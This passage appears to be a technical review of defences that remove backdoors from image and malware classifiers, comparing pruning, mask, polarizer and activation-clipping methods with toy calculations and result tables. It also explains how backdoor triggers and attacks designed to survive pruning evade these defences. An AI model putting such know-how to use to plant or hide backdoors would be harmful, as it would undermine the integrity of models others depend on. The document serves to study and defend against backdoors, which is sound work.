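‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x′)‖ ≤ L × ‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′.

L is the most that the channel's output can change per unit of change in the image. The exact value is hard to compute, but the weights give an upper bound. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, and the matrix's spectral norm, σ(W), is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. ReLU never makes a difference larger. Multiplying the factors for successive layers gives

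L of channel k in layer l ≤ ‖wₖ‖ × σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(Wₗ₋₁),

where wₖ is the row of weights that feeds channel k. All the channels in a layer share every factor except ‖wₖ‖, so the defender only has to compare their own weights. For a convolutional channel, Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter as a table, with one row for each input channel and one column for each position in the filter, and use the spectral norm of that table as the score. If batch normalisation follows the convolution, they include its rescaling of the channel in the weights first.

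The defender removes channel k if

score of k > mean score in the layer + u × standard deviation of the scores in the layer.

To check that the score is relevant, Zheng and colleagues planted a BadNets backdoor in a ResNet-18, a common image classifier. Most channels with an extreme trigger-activated change also had an abnormally high bound.

Suppose a layer has 64 channels, of which 63 score 1 and one, the trigger channel, scores 3. The mean is 1.03 and the standard deviation is 0.25. At u = 3, the threshold is three standard deviations above the mean, or 1.78, so the rule removes the trigger channel. If eight of the 64 channels score 3, the mean rises to 1.25 and the standard deviation to 0.66, which raises the threshold to 3.23, and the rule removes nothing. More generally, at most a fraction 1/(1 + u²) of the values can lie more than u standard deviations above the mean, so the rule can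 remove at most a tenth of a layer at u = 3 and a twenty-sixth at u = 5.

The method requires no data and took 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Against seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it cut the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.03% to 93.36%. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR fell from 97.47% to 1.89%. Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10 and u = 5 for Tiny ImageNet, and found that the best value for VGG-16, an older network, was about 9. They recommend 3 to 4 for most networks, but a defender with no data can't check whether the chosen value has damaged the model.

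The method did much worse when Lin, Liu and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities* (2024). The average ASR was still 78.01%. For BadNets it was 77.50%, compared with 1.38% in Zheng and colleagues' own experiment. Lin and colleagues suspect the architecture is the cause, because the method computes its score only where batch normalisation follows a convolution, and their variant of ResNet-18 orders its layers differently. That can't be the full explanation, because the ASR also stayed above 98% for four of the eight attacks in VGG19 with batch normalisation, where the layers are in the usual order. The size of a channel's weights probably depends on many details of training unrelated to a backdoor.

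### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning: damage, recovery and removal

Li and colleagues find trigger channels by first damaging the network. Their method has three steps:

1. **Unlearning.** Train the network to make mistakes, by raising the cross-entropy on clean images instead of lowering it. This changes all the weights and stops when accuracy falls to the level of guessing, which is 10% for ten classes.
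2. **Recovery.** Freeze the damaged weights and give each channel a multiplier, which starts at 1 and must stay between 0 and 1. Train only the multipliers, to classify the same images correctly again.
3. **Pruning.** Go back to the original network and remove the channels whose multipliers ended below a threshold.

Each channel's multiplier is its score. Recovery has to work on whole channels because adjusting individual weights would reverse the damage. When Li and colleagues ran both steps on individual weights, or both on whole channels, the backdoor features hardly changed.

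Unlearning also reveals the attacker's target class, because the damaged network tends to assign every clean image to that class. This method identified the target correctly every time for all ten attacks tested.

This tendency helps explain why recovery works. Suppose that unlearning has lowered the weight on channel a from 3 to 2.5 and made channel t active at 1 on clean images. A clean A image now scores 2.5 for A and 4 for B. The multiplier on a is already at its maximum, so recovery has to lower the multiplier on t. Once t's multiplier is below 2.5/4 = 0.625, the network classifies the image as A again. It still classifies B images correctly because of channel b. Channel t is then removed from the original network because its multiplier is low.

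With 500 clean images, the method cut the average ASR of twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.34% to 5.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. The worst result was 15.24%, for an attack called Dynamic that varies its trigger from image to image. Against BadNets, removing 41 of the network's roughly 4,800 channels was enough. The results for that network at different thresholds show how abruptly a backdoor can fail:

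| Threshold | Channels removed | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.5% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.2% | 92.22% |
| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

The defender can see the accuracy but not the attack success rate. Pruning at a threshold of 0.65 would have lowered accuracy by 0.6 points and left most of the backdoor intact. Li and colleagues therefore keep pruning until accuracy has dropped by about two points, which works here but assumes that the backdoor fails before accuracy falls that far.

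That assumption becomes risky when the attacker poisons few images. With only 250 poisoned images, the method eliminated the BadNets backdoor, but clean accuracy fell from 92.36% to 56.32%, and fine-tuning raised it to only 77.29%. Li and colleagues suggest that a rarer trigger makes its neurons harder to distinguish from useful ones. More clean data didn't necessarily help. When they used 5,000 clean images instead of 500, accuracy dropped below 30% for some attacks, possibly because the method removed more useful channels.

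### TSBD: resetting the weights that change most

TSBD (Two-Stage Backdoor Defense), the method that Lin and colleagues propose, also starts by unlearning clean data. Its score is the distance that a channel's weights move in the process:

weight change of channel k = sum over its weights of |weight after unlearning − weight before|.

Lin and colleagues derived this score by comparing two kinds of unlearning. Clean unlearning raises the loss on clean images, while poison unlearning raises the loss on triggered images labelled with the target class until the backdoor stops working. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can't do poison unlearning, but researchers who planted the backdoor can. In four backdoored networks, the neurons whose weights changed most under clean unlearning also tended to change most under poison unlearning.

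This conflicts with how Li and colleagues explain their own method. They argue that clean unlearning mostly changes the neurons for clean features and leaves the backdoor neurons nearly intact. If so, a defender who skipped the recovery step should remove the neurons that changed *least*. Lin and colleagues instead found that clean unlearning raised the neurons' activations on triggered images and barely affected their activations on clean ones. Both accounts agree that the backdoor can survive unlearning, but they disagree about whether its weights change.

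A calculation on the toy classifier shows how Lin and colleagues could be right. On a clean A image where t is 0.1, one step of unlearning raises the constant of channel t by 0.277 times the learning rate and lowers that of channel a by 0.207 times the learning rate, because t has an outgoing weight of 4 and a has one of 3. Strengthening a shortcut that already leads to the wrong class is the easiest way to make the network fail on A images. Clean B images lower t again, but by less as t grows.

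Lin and colleagues also tested the rankings against the trigger-activated change, which they could compute because they knew the triggers. They found more of the most affected channels by weight change than by average activation, the Lipschitz bound or Li and colleagues' multipliers, whatever share of the channels they selected. This is fairly direct evidence for the weight-change score, although it comes from the method's developers.

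**Resetting.** The defender selects the 15% of neurons whose weights changed most and pools all their weights. In the original network, she then sets to zero the 70% of pooled weights that changed most. She keeps the rest because these neurons also help with clean images. Lin and colleagues compared zeroing the selected neurons completely with zeroing only their most changed weights, at the point where the BadNets backdoor first stopped working. Clean accuracy was 69.53% with the first method and 80.94% with the second.

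**Fine-tuning.** The network then has to regain its accuracy without relearning the backdoor. Lin and colleagues had noticed that neurons in backdoored networks have larger gradients than those in clean networks, so they penalise the size of the gradient:

loss = L(w) + λ × ‖g‖,

where L is the cross-entropy on clean images and g is its gradient at the current weights w. Minimising this exactly would require second derivatives. TSBD approximates it by computing the gradient twice, at w and at slightly disturbed weights, and updating with

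(1 − α) × gradient at w + α × gradient at (w + r × g/‖g‖).

The settings are r = 0.05 and α = λ/r = 0.7. FT-SAM also uses the gradient at disturbed weights, but it uses no other gradient and lets large weights move further.

Resetting accounts for most of the backdoor removal. Against four attacks, it reduced the ASR to zero, with clean accuracy between 80.94% and 83.10%. Plain fine-tuning then restored accuracy to about 91% but also revived part of the backdoor, raising the ASR to 7.6% for SSBA. Fine-tuning with the gradient penalty kept SSBA's ASR to 1.66%, but the penalty made almost no difference for BadNets.

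Lin and colleagues tested TSBD and competing defences on eight attacks. Those not yet described include Input-aware, which generates a trigger for each image; LF, which uses a smooth low-frequency pattern; SIG, which uses a faint wave pattern; and Trojan, which uses a pattern designed to excite chosen neurons. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

| Attack | No defence | Plain fine-tuning | Fine-Pruning | Channel Lipschitzness | Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | TSBD |
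|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.03% | 1.48% | 57.13% | 77.50% | 24.97% | 1.31% |
| Blended | 99.92% | 96.11% | 99.26% | 99.74% | 79.74% | 2.61% |
| Input-aware | 98.26% | 1.72% | 0.04% | 2.17% | 1.84% | 1.94% |
| LF | 99.28% | 78.44% | 98.97% | 99.18% | 7.02% | 2.64% |
| SIG | 98.27% | 2.37% | 26.20% | 98.91% | 98.27% | 1.27% |
| SSBA | 97.86% | 74.79% | 83.50% | 68.13% | 17.89% | 1.66% |
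| Trojan | 100.00% | 5.99% | 71.17% | 100.00% | 3.59% | 5.06% |
| WaNet | 89.73% | 17.10% | 1.09% | 78.42% | 0.96% | 0.88% |
| Average ASR | 97.29% | 34.75% | 54.67% | 78.01% | 29.28% | 2.18% |
| Average clean accuracy | 91.34% | 92.13% | 91.84% | 89.32% | 88.99% | 91.70% |

TSBD is the only one of these methods that worked against all eight attacks. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because three of the attacks had left weaker networks; on the other five, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.0 points. On Tiny ImageNet, with seven attacks, TSBD cut the average ASR from 99.19% to 1.01%, while accuracy fell from 56.22% to 53.83%. It also worked against two attacks on a vision transformer, an image classifier built much like a language model. Like Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, it was less effective when the attacker had poisoned only 1% of the images.

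On average, Fine-Pruning did worse than plain fine-tuning, so removing the quietest channels first seems to have hurt the defence in this setup. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Lin and colleagues ran the competing methods with a benchmark's recommended settings and gave Reconstructive Neuron Pruning only a tenth as much clean data as the others, since it failed with the full amount. Reconstructive Neuron Pruning removed nothing from the SIG network, where Li and colleagues had reported an ASR of 0.43%. TSBD's figures may also look worse when other researchers test it.

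### A few separable channels

All four methods assume that a few channels carry the backdoor and that a defender can separate these from the channels needed for clean images.

The 41 channels in the BadNets network are good evidence that a backdoor can be concentrated in a few channels, but that doesn't always make it easy to find or remove. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) describe an attacker who edits the weights directly and puts the backdoor into a small subset of them. Nothing obvious distinguishes the few channels that carry such a backdoor, and the paper reports that it can be harder to detect and repair than one that comes from poisoned data.

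Which channels stand out also depends on the method. If t is exactly zero on clean images, Fine-Pruning removes it at once, but clean unlearning gives it no gradient, so in the toy classifier TSBD would rank t last and its recovery multiplier would stay at 1. If t leaks a little, unlearning can expose it. If t is as active on clean images as the useful channels, its activity gives Fine-Pruning no basis for removing it. This may partly explain why the results vary so much from attack to attack. Fine-Pruning had the lowest ASR in the table against Input-aware and one of the highest against LF.

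The harder problem is that the same neurons may serve both the clean task and the backdoor. Li and colleagues allow for this overlap in their formulation, and TSBD keeps some of the weights in its selected neurons because of it. In the attack that prepares for pruning, channel b recognises class B and also carries the trigger. Removing b would stop the model recognising class B, but leaving it unchanged would preserve the backdoor. Multiplying its activation by 0.4 would give a triggered A image 3 points for A and only 2.4 for B, and the model would still classify clean B images as B.

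## What does a learned mask over channels do that removal does not?

A mask has one multiplier for each channel, usually between 0 and 1. The defender freezes the weights and trains only the multipliers, as in the recovery step of Reconstructive Neuron Pruning. A multiplier of 0 removes a channel, and a value between 0 and 1 weakens its output. Training adjusts all the multipliers together to reduce the network's errors, whereas pruning by a fixed score treats each channel separately.

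If a multiplier m scales channel t in the toy classifier, a triggered A image scores 3 for A and 4 × 2m = 8m for B, so the network classifies it as A whenever m is below 0.375. Clean images keep their scores at any m because t is zero on them. A mask can also stop the attack designed to survive pruning. Any multiplier between 0 and 0.5 on the shared channel b defeats the trigger and still lets clean B images score highest for B.

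These values are hard to find without the trigger. If t is zero on clean images, training a mask on them leaves m at 1, just as plain fine-tuning leaves v at 4. The defender has to activate the backdoor another way, such as by disturbing the neurons or altering the images.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning: training masks under noise

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, trained masks under the kind of neuron noise that BAN later used to fine-tune weights. Backdoored networks made more errors under this noise than a clean one did. The training problem is

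minimise over m: α × L(mw, c) + (1 − α) × maximum over δ and ξ of L((m + δ)w, (1 + ξ)c).

Here w stands for the weights that feed each neuron, c for the constants, m for the masks and L for the cross-entropy on clean images. Each δ and ξ must stay between −ε and ε. The term with α preserves ordinary accuracy, and the other term keeps the loss low under the worst noise. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.4, most of the emphasis is on the noise. Each training step has three parts:

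1. Draw random values of δ and ξ within the limits.
2. Move each one by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and cut it back to the limits.
3. Change the masks by one gradient step to lower the whole objective, and keep them between 0 and 1.

The random start matters because an inactive channel has no gradient to show which direction would activate it.

Channel t from the BAN example receives a weighted input of 0.4 from a clean A image and has a constant of −0.5, so it is inactive. The strongest noise raises its activation to 1.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.26. If the noise also weakens channel a from 1 to 0.6, the image scores 1.8 for A and 1.04 for B. The mask on t then has a gradient of 0.51, which pushes the mask down. The mask on a has a gradient of −0.96, which would push it up if it were not already at its maximum of 1.

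The mask on t keeps falling until it reaches m = 0.35, where the channel stays inactive even under the strongest noise. A triggered image, whose weighted input is 2.5, then gives t an activation of 0.375. B scores 1.5, and the backdoor no longer works.

After 2,000 steps, however, Wu and Wang set every mask below 0.2 to 0 and all the others to 1, so no in-between values remain. In this example, that would reset the mask on t from 0.35 to 1 and restore the backdoor. In their tests on BadNets backdoors in four types of network, any threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 worked, so the masks on the real trigger channels probably ended lower than 0.35. But the finished defence still removes channels, and it can't partly suppress one that the clean task also needs.

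The defence used 500 clean images, 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. On a ResNet-18, which has 11 million weights, it trains 4,810 masks. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.6% to 1.2%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.0% to 92.5%. Fine-tuning at a high learning rate lowered the ASR to 3.0% but reduced accuracy by seven points.

The noise is essential. When Wu and Wang trained the masks without it, the ASR stayed high throughout and no mask came close to 0. But more noise is not always better. At ε = 0.4, one noise step per batch removed 233 neurons and left the Blended attack with an ASR of 0.46%. Ten steps removed 296 neurons but left an ASR of 31.34%, because the stronger noise made many harmless neurons look suspicious. At ε = 0.1, ten steps worked better, leaving an ASR of 0.90% compared with 65.19% for one step. Wu and Wang consider the method insensitive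 to its settings, which seems too generous, since a defender without the trigger can't tell which combinations of settings have failed.

### Neural Mask Fine-Tuning: training masks on mixed images

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, replace the search for harmful noise with MixUp, a standard way of creating extra training images. MixUp blends two clean images and their labels in the same proportion:

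mixed image = λ × image 1 + (1 − λ) × image 2.

If λ is 0.7 and the images belong to classes A and B, the blend's label is 70% A and 30% B. The defender trains the masks on these blends and does not round the mask values afterwards. Unlike Adversarial Neuron Pruning, the method can therefore leave a channel partly active.

Karim and colleagues justify MixUp with a theorem. Ideally, the defender would train on triggered images with their correct labels. For a two-class, fully connected network, the theorem states that the MixUp loss is at least as large as this ideal loss, so reducing it to nearly zero would also make the network classify triggered images correctly. The condition is

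size of trigger ≤ R × average of (1 − λ) × length of the shortest image,

where the length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, and the size of the trigger is the length of the change it makes. R is the smallest cosine between any clean image and the gradient of the network's score for that image.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a 3-by-3 patch changes each pixel it covers in a 32-by-32 image by about a typical pixel value. The length of the change is then √(9/1,024), or about 9%, of the image's length. If λ averages one half, the theorem covers this small patch only if the cosine is at least 0.19 for every clean image. As printed, R is also negative whenever the network assigns any of the images to the class with negative scores, which would rule out every trigger. The formula presumably needs an absolute value.

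The proof, which Karim and colleagues give in their supplement, makes two other assumptions that are harder to fix. The first is that the network is no more sensitive to the trigger than to the clean image. That should be true after a successful repair, but a backdoored network is unusually sensitive to its trigger. In the toy classifier, the trigger adds 8 points to B, while the features of class A add only 3 to A. The second is that the score of a triggered image equals the score of the clean image plus the score of the trigger alone, which fails when the trigger switches on a channel that was inactive.

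MixUp can't activate every kind of trigger channel either. In the first layer, a channel's weighted sum for a blended image is the average of its sums for the two source images, weighted by λ and 1 − λ. If both sums are below zero, so is the average, and the channel stays inactive. Blending can activate an inactive channel only in deeper layers, where earlier ReLUs can make the blend's sum differ from this average.

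The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. When Karim and colleagues replaced MixUp with CutMix, AugMix or Cutout, three other ways of altering images, the ASR was still low for BadNets and SIG, at 5% to 8%. But for Blended it was above 99%, compared with 0.31% using MixUp. MixUp may work well here because it resembles the way the Blended attack adds its trigger.

The complete training problem is

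minimise over m: MixUp loss + η × sum over channels of |1 − m|.

The second term, the mask regulariser, penalises every departure from the original network. Its strength is η = 0.0005 divided by the number of clean images per class. If 4,800 masks average 0.7, the penalty is 0.72 with one image per class, which is large enough to counterbalance the classification loss, and about 0.014 with 50. The penalty is therefore largest when the network could easily overfit. Without it, clean accuracy was about seven points lower in the smallest tests. The drawback is that it also pulls the mask of a dormant trigger channel back towards 1 unless the blends activate that channel.

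The masks in each layer also have a minimum value, which falls with depth. With the settings that worked best in a sensitivity test, the minimum is 0.8 × e^(−0.5 × layer), or 0.29 in the second layer and 0.07 in the fifth. The first layer has no masks, because its general-purpose features help accuracy.

With 500 clean images, the method cut the average attack success rate (ASR) of 14 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 99.3% to under 4% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. In the same comparison, Adversarial Neuron Pruning left an average ASR of 6.7% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.9 points. The method's highest ASR was 21.60%, for an attack that combines features of ordinary images instead of adding a pattern. With ten images, one from each class, the ASR was between 5% and 6.5% for three attacks, but clean accuracy fell to between 80% and 82%.

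### Invertible masks: checking what the removed channels do

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*, train a mask together with its inverse. The mask should remove the backdoor and preserve the clean task, while the inverse should do the opposite. Each channel has two trained values between 0 and 1, here called r and s:

mask = σ(k(r − 0.5)) + s × σ(k(0.5 − r))

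inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − r)) + s × σ(k(r − 0.5)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and k = 20. If s is 0 and r is 0.9, the mask is almost 1 and its inverse almost 0. If r is 0.1, they swap. If s is 1, both are 1 and the channel stays in both versions of the network. This option is necessary because two halves with no channels in common would rarely both work.

Training starts by finding a mask that preserves the network's answers on clean images and an inverse that spoils them. It then alternates between two problems:

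1. **Inner problem.** For each clean image, find a change that alters the answer of the full network, such that the inverse-masked network gives the same wrong answer.
2. **Outer problem.** Update r and s so that the masked network gives the original answer on the changed image, while the requirements on clean images still hold. A penalty on s discourages the method from sharing every channel.

In the toy classifier, the ideal mask keeps a and b, and its inverse keeps only t. An image change that activates b could make the full network output B, but the inverse network would not, because it lacks b. Both networks give the wrong answer only if the change activates t, so the inner search finds something that works like the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues' results support this reasoning. The final ASR tended to be lower when more of the changed images were classified as the attacker's target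 class.

Tests of the method covered 288 combinations of eight attacks, four network types, three datasets and three poisoning rates. The table gives median results with 2, 10 and 100 clean images per class. Accuracy loss is a percentage of the original clean accuracy.

| Method | ASR, 2 images | ASR, 10 images | ASR, 100 images | Accuracy loss, 2 images | Accuracy loss, 10 images | Accuracy loss, 100 images |
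|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 29.5% | 6.0% | 12.4% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 51.4% | 25.2% | 16.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Neural Mask Fine-Tuning | 48.6% | 52.0% | 34.5% | 8.6% | 3.8% | 1.4% |
| Invertible masks | 5.6% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 17.3% | 9.8% | 6.5% |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% | 4.8% | 3.3% | 19.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The two older mask methods did far worse here than in their developers' tests. A lack of data can't fully explain this, because 100 images per class is twice what Karim and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Dunnett and colleagues also tested lower poisoning rates and more types of network, which may have made the backdoors harder to remove. Even Fine-Pruning, from 2018, had a lower median ASR than either method at every data size, although it also fine-tunes the weights.

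Invertible masks had a consistently low median ASR but reduced accuracy considerably. Their clearest advantage over FT-SAM is in restoring the correct answer to triggered images, which a low ASR does not guarantee. With two images per class, the masks restored accuracy on triggered images to 61% of the original clean accuracy, compared with 45% for FT-SAM. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better, at 84% against 79%.

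The method also failed in some settings. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, the BadNets backdoor still had an ASR of 63.0% with 100 images per class. Dunnett and colleagues nevertheless describe the ImageNette results as closely matching those on other datasets. In a vision transformer, the Input-aware attack's ASR stayed above 67% at every data size. Results can depend heavily on the strength of the penalty on s. In one test, raising it from 10 to 15 increased the Input-aware attack's ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%.

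### The neural polarizer: mixing channels instead of scaling them

A mask can only scale each channel separately. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Neural Polarizer* (2023), insert one trainable layer into the frozen network instead. (The first two authors also developed FT-SAM.) At each position in the image, the layer computes

new activation of channel i = sum over channels j of Mᵢⱼ × old activation of channel j + constant.

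A mask is the special case in which every Mᵢⱼ with i ≠ j is zero. When these entries are not zero, the layer can subtract one channel from another. Suppose the trigger in the toy classifier sets t to 2 and also raises b to 1. With t set to zero, a triggered A image still scores 3 for each class. A mask would also have to weaken b, but the polarizer can replace b with b − 0.5t. The image then scores 3 for A and 0 for B, and clean B images keep their full score.

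The layer starts as an identity function. For each clean image, the defender guesses that the attacker's target is the most likely wrong class and searches for a small image change that moves the model's prediction towards that class. The defender then trains the layer so that the model classifies both the original and the changed image correctly, with an extra penalty on the guessed class. The method assumes that these changes activate the same features as the real trigger.

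That step accounts for much of the success. When Zhu and colleagues trained the layer only on clean images, the ASR fell to 1.18% for BadNets but stayed at 99.63% for Blended and 95.90% for LF. With the complete loss, the ASR for Blended and LF fell to 0.41% and 0.21%. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, using 5% of the clean training data, the polarizer reduced the average ASR from 95.17% to 1.62%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.95% to 90.75%. With the same data, Adversarial Neuron Pruning kept accuracy at 92.75% but left an ASR of 23.00%. On Tiny ImageNet, the polarizer had both a lower ASR than pruning (2.17% against 15.87%) and higher accuracy (50.54% against 42.64%).

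### PBP: a mask on the direction of learning

In *PBP* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2024), the mask acts on the training updates, not on the activations. The method repairs malware classifiers, where a trigger is a set of file features that makes malicious software look benign. It has two stages:

1. **Finding the neurons.** The defender trains a new network from random weights on her clean data. It must classify files correctly and also match the mean and variance of the backdoored network's activations in each layer. In each layer, she selects the neurons with the largest gradients during this training.
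2. **Fine-tuning.** She adds random noise to the backdoored network's weights and fine-tunes it on clean data. In every other iteration, she reverses the sign of the update for the selected neurons.

The reversed updates raise the loss instead of lowering it, and the ordinary iterations in between limit the damage to clean accuracy.

The first stage assumes that a backdoor leaves a trace in the activation statistics, but this trace can be faint. If a channel has an activation of 2 on the 0.5% of training examples that contain the trigger and zero on the rest, its mean is 0.01 and its variance about 0.02. Many neurons that matter for ordinary classification will also have large gradients while the new network learns, so the selection is unlikely to isolate the backdoor precisely.

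Nguyen and colleagues tested the method with 10% of the training data on EMBER, a collection of Windows files, and AndroZoo, a collection of Android apps. On EMBER, the ASR fell from about 99% to between 15% and 18%, while plain fine-tuning, Feature Shift Tuning and three other variants all left it above 99%. On AndroZoo, it fell from between 83% and 100% to between 1% and 13%. In their abstract, they claim that the method reduces the ASR to almost 0% with only 1% of the data, but on EMBER it was still at least 15% with 10% of the data.

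The EMBER results are also hard to attribute to backdoor removal alone. The trigger consists of features typical of harmless files, and it fooled even a network trained without poison up to 90% of the time. PBP therefore pushed the ASR well below that of a clean network, which means it made the classifier more likely to call any file malicious. Clean accuracy fell by about 2.5 points on EMBER and 1.8 on AndroZoo, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute the loss to false alarms. If nearly all the new errors on AndroZoo are false alarms, about one in fifty harmless apps would be newly flagged as malicious.

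### Does training fewer numbers reduce the need for data?

The methods train very different amounts of the network. The counts below are for a ResNet-18, and those for the last three methods are calculated from its architecture.

| Method | Numbers trained | Clean CIFAR-10 images in the main tests |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 4,810 | 500 |
| Neural Mask Fine-Tuning | about 4,750 | 500 |
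| Invertible masks | about 9,600 | 20 to 1,000 |
| Neural polarizer | about 260,000 | 2,500 |

PBP updates the whole network, and its main tests used only malware data, so its results can't be compared directly with these.

Wu and Wang argue that masks need little data because there are so few of them. A small test by Zhu and colleagues allows a direct check, since it gave Adversarial Neuron Pruning and the polarizer the same clean images from CIFAR-10:

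| Attack | Clean images | ASR, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | ASR, polarizer | Accuracy, Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Accuracy, polarizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 5.50% | 1.38% | 91.53% | 87.58% |
| BadNets | 50 | 1.52% | 0.20% | 85.57% | 86.91% |
| SSBA | 500 | 28.67% | 0.43% | 92.06% | 90.48% |
| SSBA | 50 | 22.28% | 8.97% | 88.31% | 89.48% |
| LF | 500 | 46.70% | 0.99% | 92.74% | 90.21% |
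| LF | 50 | 18.77% | 10.83% | 89.99% | 88.18% |

Adversarial Neuron Pruning lost an average of 4.2 points of accuracy when it had 50 images instead of 500, while the polarizer lost only 1.2, although the polarizer trains more than 50 times as many parameters. So training few parameters doesn't guarantee that a defence works well with little data. The polarizer starts as an identity function and can make small adjustments to many channels, whereas Adversarial Neuron Pruning has to keep or remove each one completely. That may be why the polarizer lost less accuracy, but the two methods also train on different losses, so this test doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

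## Does limiting the size or number of activations stop a trigger?

Activation clipping caps the size of each activation, and activation sparsity caps the number of units active for any one input. These limits only matter when an input exceeds them, whereas a mask scales a channel equally for every input. Clipping and sparsity can have opposite effects on a trigger, because clipping shrinks the largest activations while sparsity keeps them and discards the rest.

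Clipping replaces each activation with

clipped activation = min(activation, cap).

In the toy classifier, a triggered A image sets a to 1 and t to 2. Capping every channel at 0.5 reduces both to 0.5, so A scores 1.5, B scores 2 and the classifier still picks B. No other shared cap stops the trigger either, because t's outgoing weight is 4 and a's is only 3. A cap below 0.75 on t alone does stop it, without changing any clean score. Each channel therefore needs its own cap, and the defender has to choose the caps without seeing the trigger.

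### Setting the caps from clean data

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, argue that triggers cause unusually large activations. The features of an ordinary class vary from image to image, but the trigger is much the same in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it. The trigger also has to outweigh the features of the image's true class. Suppose a linear classifier scores the labelled class of every training image at least τ points above any other class. On a clean A image, A then leads B by at least τ. To make B lead by at least τ instead, the trigger must add at least 2τ. In the toy classifier, A leads by 3 on a clean A image and the trigger adds 8, which is more than the required 6.

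Their clipping method, MM-BM, leaves the weights alone and trains only the caps, with the loss

loss = average squared change in the class scores on clean images + λ × sum over layers of the length of the layer's list of caps.

The caps start too high to have any effect, and the second term lowers them. The method adjusts λ to keep accuracy on the clean images above a chosen level, such as 95%.

This limits the dormant channel that plain fine-tuning can't change. If t is zero on clean images, lowering its cap doesn't alter any clean score, so nothing stops the cap from falling towards zero. Lowering the caps on a and b below 1 does alter clean scores, so with λ held at 0.1 they settle at about 0.98.

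Clipping is less useful when the trigger works through a channel that clean images also need. In the attack designed to withstand pruning, channel b is 1 on clean B images and 2 on triggered images. A cap of 1 does not affect clean images, but it only lowers a triggered A image's score for B from 6 to 3, which ties with its score for A.

A year later, Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, changed what the second term penalises. A class's margin is its score minus the highest score of any other class. For each class, the new method, MMAC, starts from random pixels and adjusts them until the margin is as large as possible. It then trains the caps, one per channel, with the loss

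loss = average squared change in the class scores on clean images + λ × average over classes of the largest margins found,

and repeats the search every few steps. In the toy classifier, an image that sets b to 1 and t to 2 gives B a margin of 11. Capping t at zero reduces this to 3, the same as A's largest margin on clean images.

Wang and colleagues compared the two clipping methods with earlier defences on CIFAR-10, using a tenth as many clean images for clipping as for Fine-Pruning. Chessboard is a faint pattern over the whole image, while the blended trigger here covers only a small patch. The clean-label attack labels its poisoned images correctly. The table shows the ASR, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

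| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | MM-BM | MMAC | MMAC with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.26% | 55.53% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% |
| BadNets | 99.41% | 86.49% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
| Blended patch | 95.08% | 84.44% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% |
| WaNet | 96.25% | 0.37% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Input-aware | 94.26% | 4.09% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% |
| Clean-label | 94.13% | 13.81% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% |
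| Average clean accuracy | 90.79% | 90.22% | 87.46% | 87.96% | 88.60% |

Both clipping methods worked well except against the chessboard trigger, which raises activations only slightly above their clean levels. To see why this is a problem, suppose the toy classifier's trigger instead gets its 8 points from 16 channels, each with an outgoing weight of 0.5 to B. Each channel reaches 1 on some clean images, but no clean image activates more than two at once. The trigger sets all 16 to 1, so capping each channel at 1 removes nothing. MMAC should cope better because it penalises the combined effect on the scores, and its ASR was much lower than MM-BM's. But its results for the chessboard attack had a standard deviation of 36 points, so a defender couldn't rely on it.

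Clipping also has a cost when there was never a backdoor. On clean CIFAR-10 networks, MMAC lowered accuracy from 91.41% to 87.47%.

The last column of the table comes from using the capped network as a detector. For each input, Wang and colleagues measure how much the caps reduce the margin of the original network's answer. If the reduction is far outside the range for clean images, they treat the input as triggered and take the capped network's best answer other than the original one. Every detected attack therefore fails, but the new answer may still be wrong. Against the chessboard trigger, the ASR fell to 0.45%, but the method classified only 67.35% of triggered images correctly. The defender must also run both networks on every input, and the original network keeps its backdoor.

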